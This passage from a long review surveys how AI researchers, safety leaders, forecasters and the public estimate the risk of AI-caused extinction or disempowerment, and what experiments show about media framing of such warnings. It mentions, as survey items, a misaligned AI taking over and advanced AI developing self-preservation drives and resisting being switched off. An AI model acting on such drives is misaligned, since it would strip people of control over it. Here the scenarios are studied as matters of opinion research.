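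The 3.4% is compatible with the 5% from AI Impacts because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy or disempower humanity, and be nearly certain that faked videos will distort the next election. This person would put the probability of catastrophe at 5% but name misinformation as their biggest worry. If every researcher were like that, the median probability would be 5% and the share naming existential risk as their biggest worry would be zero.

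AI Impacts found much the same order of worries when it asked researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But more than 30% said the same of every scenario, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. Researchers who don't name existential risk first may therefore still take it seriously.

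So Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", answers a question the researchers weren't asked. The results show that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, which is a useful corrective to some coverage, but they can't show how many are concerned about it, just as a list of people's favourite foods can't show who dislikes bread. Grace, who has a rival survey to defend, adds that only 4% of those invited answered the London survey and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed responses.

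Smaller surveys also found mixed views. Grace and colleagues mention one from 2022 in which 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In another, from 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up.

### From safety leaders to Nordic professors

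The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the field, gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5%, which was the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, to 95%.

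The question didn't mention AI, so the figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They also don't all refer to people dying. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad.

The organisers invited people because they worked on existential risk, and the survey covers only those who agreed to share their answers. Some in the field complained that even among people worried about AI, the guest list favoured one school of thought and left out both academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. The Harvard book talk shows how much selection alone can change a survey's result. The talk's organisers asked the audience a lightly edited AI Impacts question before the event, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

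Experts who are alarmed about AI may also have different scenarios in mind. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing *people* from using AI to seize power. On average, the leaders slightly favoured spending less on the risk of a misaligned AI taking over, though those who expected human-level AI soonest wanted to spend more.

Two surveys have come out since the warnings of September 2026. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are split over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"), three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low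 and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number. Most surveys have no good way to record that last answer, and a median leaves out the people who give it.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' participants said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The two questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, but it is consistent with researchers becoming more cautious as AI has become more capable.

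### Forecasters

The best-known attempt to apply forecasters' skill to the question was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of prediction and debate between June and October. They answered a question about extinction, and the table shows their medians alongside those from other surveys.

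| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no end date | 5% |
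| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' figure came from a small group, and its margin of error runs from roughly 0.5% to 10%. Selection may explain part of the gap, since 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may also have known something the superforecasters didn't. The tournament can't show which explanation is right, because the outcome won't be known until 2100.

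In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

"Major" here means at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the 62% is not a p(doom), the probability of an existential catastrophe. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and the internet-wide attack that Dario Amodei warned of in September would qualify on damage alone. The panel mostly expected major events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks.

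The panel's closest question to extinction was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. The experts answered it for two hypothetical scenarios, one in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
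|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Human extinction would almost certainly meet the 10% threshold, so these figures are a rough upper limit on the experts' probability of extinction. Their probability of existential catastrophe could be higher, because people could permanently lose power over their future without dying in large numbers.

Some panellists gave low forecasts because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly could happen. The median expert thought it as likely as not that the US, Britain or the EU would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These low forecasts depend partly on people acting, so they are a poor argument for doing nothing.

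The five-fold gap between the two worlds also means that much depends on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have tended to underestimate. In 2023, AI Impacts' participants expected machines to take more than a decade to solve a famous open problem in mathematics comparable to the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert prediction of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR announced a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. These underestimates are a reason to give the right-hand column of the table more weight than the left,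 though being wrong about speed doesn't make someone wrong about danger.

In that spring survey of the same panel, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study of 272 experts in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others think. They judged that, without new action, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% probability of leading to catastrophe within five years. With practical precautions, they judged that 5 would exceed that probability.

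Different definitions explain how this can be consistent with the panel's figure of 1% or less by 2030. According to the University of Queensland (2026), an outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Cybercrime reported to the FBI already cost nearly $21 billion in 2025, so an expert could expect losses to pass the financial threshold without expecting anything like the end of the world.

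### Does knowledge lead to concern?

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning to learn why experts disagree. About two-thirds were academics, many of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Roughly one in ten invitees replied.

Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups also differed on when to build human-level AI.

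Many of the experts hardly knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about four terms and counted those who had never heard of each one, or had only heard of it:

- The alignment problem: 33%.
- Scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves: 58%.
- Instrumental convergence, the argument that power helps with almost any goal: 63%.
- Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed: 77%.

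According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well.

People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some people may be sceptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it. If that is right, teaching AI researchers about safety should make them more concerned.

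The same numbers also fit the opposite explanation, that people who are already worried read about the danger and pick up the vocabulary. About ten of the 111 participants were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, while academics and engineers on average slightly agreed. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. Ten very worried people who know all the terms could produce much of a correlation that weak.

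Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of these experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The same was true of 43% for empirical risk minimization, a textbook name for something most of them do in their daily work.

Field also tested cause and effect more directly in a small experiment. Participants rated their beliefs before and after reading one of four short texts: a leading computer scientist's case for worrying about alignment, an essay on dangerous technologies in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people, split among the four texts, reached the last part of the survey,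 so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that reading one good article would change the sceptics' minds.

Longer exposure to the arguments hasn't changed views much more. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI and had them work through their differences. The concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side at 0.12%. By the end, neither side had moved substantially towards the other, though both knew the opposing arguments very well. In the AI Impacts data, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those from researchers who had hardly thought about them.

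Selection therefore looks like the better explanation for most of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. The safety researchers may still be right, since people may take up a subject because their first impression of it was sound. Experts can also change their minds. The institute asked 264 of its panellists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. About three-quarters stayed within a point of their first answer, but the average rating rose among both experts and superforecasters, and by about twice as much among the superforecasters. Watching AI improve over those nine months may have been more persuasive than reading about it.

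## Does media framing change what people believe?

Most people learn about AI's dangers from the news rather than from research papers. Critics of alarming coverage tend to assume that the news is full of extinction stories and that readers believe them. Researchers have studied the coverage by counting articles, and its effects by showing texts to thousands of people and questioning them afterwards. Much of this work is about framing, meaning which aspects of a subject a report stresses and the words it uses.

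### How much of the coverage is about existential risk

Existential risk makes up a small part of news coverage of AI, and even of coverage of its harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles from news sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that described at least one harm from AI and to sort the harms by type.

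| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article can appear in several rows. The 7.2% comes to about 1,180 articles, under 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers started with. A passing remark about extinction could be enough for an article to count.

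These figures are rough. The researchers could use only free sites, which leaves out many influential newspapers, and GPT-4o plainly miscategorized 14.6% of the harms in a test sample. The data also end almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (9.1% of articles) than left-wing ones (6.8%). The same researchers looked more closely at American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers 12,385 articles from six countries. When writing about unsafe AI, right-wing outlets tended to mean systems that might wipe out humankind or take control of civilisation, while left-wing outlets tended to mean systems that work badly, such as a chatbot whose guardrails are easy to break. The paper supports this contrast with examples rather than counts, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles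 came from outlets rated as right-wing.

The contrast fits the 2023 polls, in which the right was somewhat more worried than the left that AI might threaten humanity. But outlets also choose stories to suit their existing readers, so the match doesn't show that the coverage caused the opinions.

### The British press after ChatGPT

British newspapers sounded much more alarmed in early 2023. Roe and Perkins sorted UK headlines about AI from the first five months of that year, and 37% fell under "impending danger", the largest group. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) cites this figure as background to a closer study of existential risk in the UK press. The 37% isn't comparable with the 7.2%, because a danger can be impending without threatening extinction. The open letter calling for a pause was also published in those months, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google.

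Horváthová, who wrote the study as a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, searched a newspaper database for articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 423 results, 196 articles from 33 newspapers were relevant. Most of these mentioned existential risk only in passing.

Horváthová then analysed five articles in detail, chosen to represent the range of coverage. Even these say little about how a catastrophe might happen. They typically quote a warning from somebody famous and move on to jobs, disinformation, competition with China or, in one case, the Scottish life sciences industry. Readers get the warning without the argument for it, which may be one reason so few people in the forum threads discussed that argument.

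The people quoted are mostly from the industry or close to it, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hinton appear often. All the sources cited in the five articles are men from rich countries. The press relied on industry sources before ChatGPT too. Horváthová cites a study of British coverage in the first eight months of 2018, where a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Musk appeared in 12% of those articles.

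The imagery comes from war and film. The Independent's headline compared the risk to nuclear war, the Times warned of an arms race, and the Daily Mail asked whether we were creating a monster that would enslave us. But a Guardian columnist used *Terminator 2* and *Star Trek* to argue that the apocalypse isn't coming, so a reference to killer robots doesn't show which side a writer is on.

Horváthová is open about being left-wing and opposing the focus on distant apocalypses, and chose the topic after noticing how often it appeared in the news. This makes the finding that most mentions are peripheral more persuasive than it would be from someone who wanted to defend the press. The conclusion that the coverage serves the industry's interests is based on a sympathetic reading of five articles, and a reader with different politics might not reach it.

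### Humanlike language

Horváthová also objects to articles that describe AI as if it were a person, for example by hoping that it will be "loyal", because this encourages readers to think of it as a being with its own intentions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this kind of wording changes opinions. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in either humanlike or non-humanlike language. Participants given the humanlike version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

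Which version people read made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, its effect on society, or nearly anything else they were asked about. An earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues (2024) found much the same for trust in AI products. Journalists may still have good reasons to avoid describing AI in humanlike language, but reading it once doesn't seem to make people more afraid of AI.

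The topic of the text mattered more. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues found that belief that AI is good for society fell, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, as did confidence in safety testing, with a factor of 37. A Bayes factor here measures how many times better the data fit a real change than no change.

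The result was inconclusive for the belief that people might lose control of AI. That is surprising, since the packet was about severe dangers from AI and the questions included whether humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off. But the group was small, at 97 people, and the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a modest change harder to detect. They also had no comparison group for this packet, only the readers' own earlier answers. Readers didn't become more pessimistic about everything, since their views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed.

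### What five headlines can do

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, ran by far the largest of these experiments on existential warnings. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

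Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with its opening text. Another read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

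Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. They realised that this question probably mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

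The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (February)* | +0.25 on a 5-point scale*, +0.31 on a 10-point scale |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (February)* | +0.12 on a 5-point scale, +0.14 on a 10-point scale |
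| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (May) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale |
| Impact of immediate harm | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (May) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. The asterisks mark the results that remained significant after a correction for this.

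In both experiments that measured it, the existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The effect was modest. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the others not changing. Some of the effect may come from reading any bad news about AI, since the control group read none.

Whatever they had read, people in the June experiment rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but gave both about the same score for how much they would matter. The other main question was about what AI could do. None of the three was about concern, and as with the poll questions, someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it. The university's press office nevertheless announced the likelihood result in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, and the paper's abstract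 describes respondents as "much more concerned" about immediate risks.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The experiments tested the common objection that existential warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised this objection before ChatGPT existed. They worried that vivid stories about superintelligence were easy to talk about and might draw attention away from more pressing problems. In a June 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature made the same case, asking people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

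The objection applies even if extinction is possible. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in 2023 that individuals and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. A minister who spends the morning on superintelligence, for example, has less time for someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a mortgage. Some critics add that the people who lose out are mostly not the ones raising the alarm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that a focus on existential risk reflects the fears of wealthy people in rich countries, while misinformation and other harms already affect poorer ones.

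The evidence counts against the objection that existential warnings distract individual readers from immediate harms. In February, people who read the existential headlines rated immediate harms slightly higher than the control group did, perhaps because reading about one danger makes a technology seem more dangerous in general.

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, when readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms lower. The drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June, partly to see whether the result would hold up, and it didn't. The June experiment was the better test because it had more participants and each rated every harm instead of one per category. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one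 as large as May's is unlikely.

The experiments can't test the claim that attention to existential risk takes money and political time away from other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's work, and cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can leave well-documented harms overlooked. A House of Lords committee similarly advised that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. Readers could remain as worried about bias as before even if foundations funded fewer projects to address it.

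The evidence from 2023, when existential risk first became a mainstream subject, is mixed. At the UK's AI safety summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk were about dangers linked to existential risk, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Nobody knows what the order or the grant would have looked like without the warnings about existential risk, so these cases can't settle whether the warnings hurt efforts to address AI's other harms. They do make it hard to argue that the warnings left little attention or money for those efforts.

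Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, used to argue that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that this argument had been wrong about both individual opinions and policy. He added that campaigners on present harms and on AI safety had often benefited from each other's work.

### Which warnings people find compelling

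Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get people to act, even if they do no harm to other causes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared these warnings with others about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

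The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Each message came up about three times per person, against different rivals. This method forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one by one often give high marks to everything.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Their best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

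That result is consistent, but it is only a ranking. One theme would finish last whether all 18 messages moved people or none did. Respondents also judged only which messages were compelling, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or contacted a politician. A compelling message may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw the threat as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

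The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, all of which campaign or advise on AI. They want the public to demand regulation and think the existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want the existential risk theme to fail. But they expected jobs and relationships to do best. Seismic's polling that June had already identified both themes as promising, and much of the paper argues for a strategy built on them.

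Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. They also have to account for *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war famous for its effect on public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that millions of viewers then could remember bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

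Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk as they heard them. The most effective argument for safety rules started with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face hack, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how the country would respond. Still, the result suggests that it may have been a mistake to make the themes compete in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, since a campaigner can use several of them in order.

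### Belief, priority and action

A warning can change people's beliefs, priorities or behavior, and one can change without the others. In The Argument's poll, most voters who expected AI to drive humanity extinct didn't name it as a top issue, so persuading more people that extinction is likely wouldn't necessarily change any votes.

Hoes and Gilardi measured belief. They also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main text doesn't report the results. Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to measuring action, though only through what people said about messages. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) is a more direct test from climate research, in which 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or one of two AI-written letters from the future, one of them personalised. Neither letter made people more willing to donate or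 more supportive of climate policies than the report did. Everyone in the trial read something about climate change, so it doesn't show whether the letters work better than reading nothing.

Results from a single experimental session are also hard to extend to months of news coverage. The experiments could exaggerate the effect of coverage, because participants are paid to read what they would normally scroll past and answer questions minutes later, before any effect has had time to fade. Hou and colleagues even excluded people who failed a reading test. Outside an experiment, people also see replies that may weaken a warning's effect. In September 2026, for example, people who read that AI might kill everyone could read within days that the president considered this a hoax.

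But the experiments could just as easily understate the effect of framing. Small changes might add up over hundreds of articles, and people also hear about the news from friends they trust. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that longer exposure to the case for worry, at the Harvard book talk, can have a larger effect, though its participants had chosen to attend. The control groups had also been exposed to the news already. By 2024 most Americans had lived through a year of headlines about AI and extinction, so Hoes and Gilardi measured only the effect of five more headlines.

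September 2026 is the closest thing to a test of saturation coverage. In polls, fear of extinction had risen among liberals but not among conservatives, who lived through the same events, so any effect of the coverage probably depended on who was reading and whom they trusted.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to a headline saying that scientists have proved superintelligent AI uncontrollable, like those that ran in 2021 and 2024. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were about existential threats in general, and Hou and colleagues' packet covered catastrophic risks but did not mention a proof.

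*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. About 12% used survey experiments and 3% analysed the news. Hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. Researchers have run large experiments on other aspects of AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a polarising political issue. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested positive and negative framings of AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans.

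A test of the control headlines would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give two groups the same short article under different headlines. One group would see the accurate headline "Scientists prove no program can check every AI for safety", and the other would see the inaccurate "Scientists prove superintelligent AI can't be controlled". A third group would read about an unrelated topic, so that they could separate the effect of the exaggeration from the effect of the subject.

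The questions afterwards would need to cover more than fear. As CSER's researchers pointed out, anyone who believes the exaggerated version has a reason to cut safety research. A frightening headline could therefore make readers more worried but less willing to support the work that might help, and researchers who asked only about worry would count this as successful persuasion. Confidence in safety testing fell after the Doomsday packet, a hint that this could happen. Researchers should also ask what readers thought the scientists had proved, where AI ranked among their other concerns, and whether they would donate part of their payment to a charity working on the problem. Asking again a month later would show whether any effects had lasted.

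Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about 250 people per headline to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary around their average. Changing only the headline may produce a difference closer to a tenth of a standard deviation. To detect that, they need about 1,600 people per headline, or 4,800 for the three groups, which is the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited in June 2024.

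## Why do commenters, the public and experts differ?

Researchers have mostly asked commenters, the public and experts different questions, so the apparent gap between the groups depends on the figures compared. The table shows the closest matches. A dash means that nobody seems to have published a comparable figure.

| Group | Median probability of catastrophe | Concern when the question names the danger | Top worry when free to name anything | Want AI slowed or stopped |
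|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online readers and commenters | – | – | People misusing AI (20 of 161 Slashdot comments) | 46% would halt it |
| US public | 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on the format | 73% | – | 77% |
| AI researchers at large | 5% | Over 30% | Malicious use (10.6%) | Over half |
| AI safety leaders | 25%, from any cause | – | – | – |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | – | – | – |

The researchers' "over 30%" is the minimum share who thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The public's 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned, so the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned are a closer match. The 46% who wanted a halt because of existential risk come from a poll of readers of the science site Live Science, cited in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Those readers chose to take part, as forum commenters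 do, but clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing a comment, so the poll may have reached people who would never post on Slashdot.

Whether the public seems more concerned than experts depends on the question and on which experts are compared. The public gives about the same probability of an AI existential catastrophe as AI researchers do, and a much lower one than AI safety leaders. The public also seems to support slowing AI down more than the researchers do. The common view that the public is dismissive and experts are worried holds only when forum commenters are compared with AI safety leaders.

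### The same questions for both groups

A few studies avoid part of this problem by asking both groups identical questions. The largest, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts, so the researchers could not weight the experts' answers to match it.

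Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, mostly in Europe, for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). They recruited through university email lists, social media and a site where people take each other's surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks a panel of the public many of its questions.

| Question | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (US, 2024) | 51% | 15% |
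| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years (US, 2024) | 35% | 20% |
| AI's present effect on society is negative (mostly Europe, 2025) | 83% | 46% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years (forecasting panel, 2026) | 42% | 57.5% |
| Median probability of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (forecasting panel, 2026) | 35% | 62% |

The public is more pessimistic than experts on the first four questions. The second is the closest to existential risk, and Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* also reports that 46% of experts thought major harm unlikely, compared with 18% of adults. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) summarises an older comparison of US voters and AI experts, which also found that the public considered risks to society as a whole more likely and more damaging than experts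 did.

The order reverses on the last question, from the Forecasting Research Institute, probably largely because the bar for a major harm event is low: only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. By contrast, "major harm to humans" sounds like a judgment of the whole technology, and an engineer could reject it while being nearly certain that faulty software will one day cause a plane crash.

The public and experts also share many concerns. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 66% of adults and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias. More than half of each group feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. However, 56% of adults were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts.

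### Who answered, and what they were asked

One explanation is that each study sampled an unusual group of people. If so, two samples of the same group should differ about as much as samples of two different groups, and they often do. Only 15% of the American experts were more concerned than excited, but 46% of the practitioners Loakman and Lin surveyed thought AI was doing society more harm than good. Among the American experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country, so a sample with more women would have given answers closer to the public's.

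The public's answers also vary between surveys. In 2024, 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public in the 2026 forecasting panel. The expert figures were similar in both, at 56% and 57.5%. Public opinion probably didn't improve that much in two years, since other polls showed it becoming more negative. The forecasting panel's public sample consists largely of unusually engaged survey-takers, reweighted to resemble the country. The 2024 survey also let people answer "equally positive and negative", and a third of adults did.

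The people counted as experts are similarly varied. Of the 272 experts in Noetel's study, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Experts also select themselves by choosing whether to stay in a study. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out of its 2022 tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

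Selection and wording can therefore explain much of the disagreement between headlines, but they don't easily explain the 36-point gap in concern in the 2024 surveys, which used the same question and a random sample of the public.

### An evening at Harvard

Perhaps people differ because only some of them know the arguments for existential risk. If so, those who know the arguments should be more worried, and newcomers should become more worried after hearing them.

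*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that Greg Kestin and Nate Soares gave the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

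The survey used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Respondents were told to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, and chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

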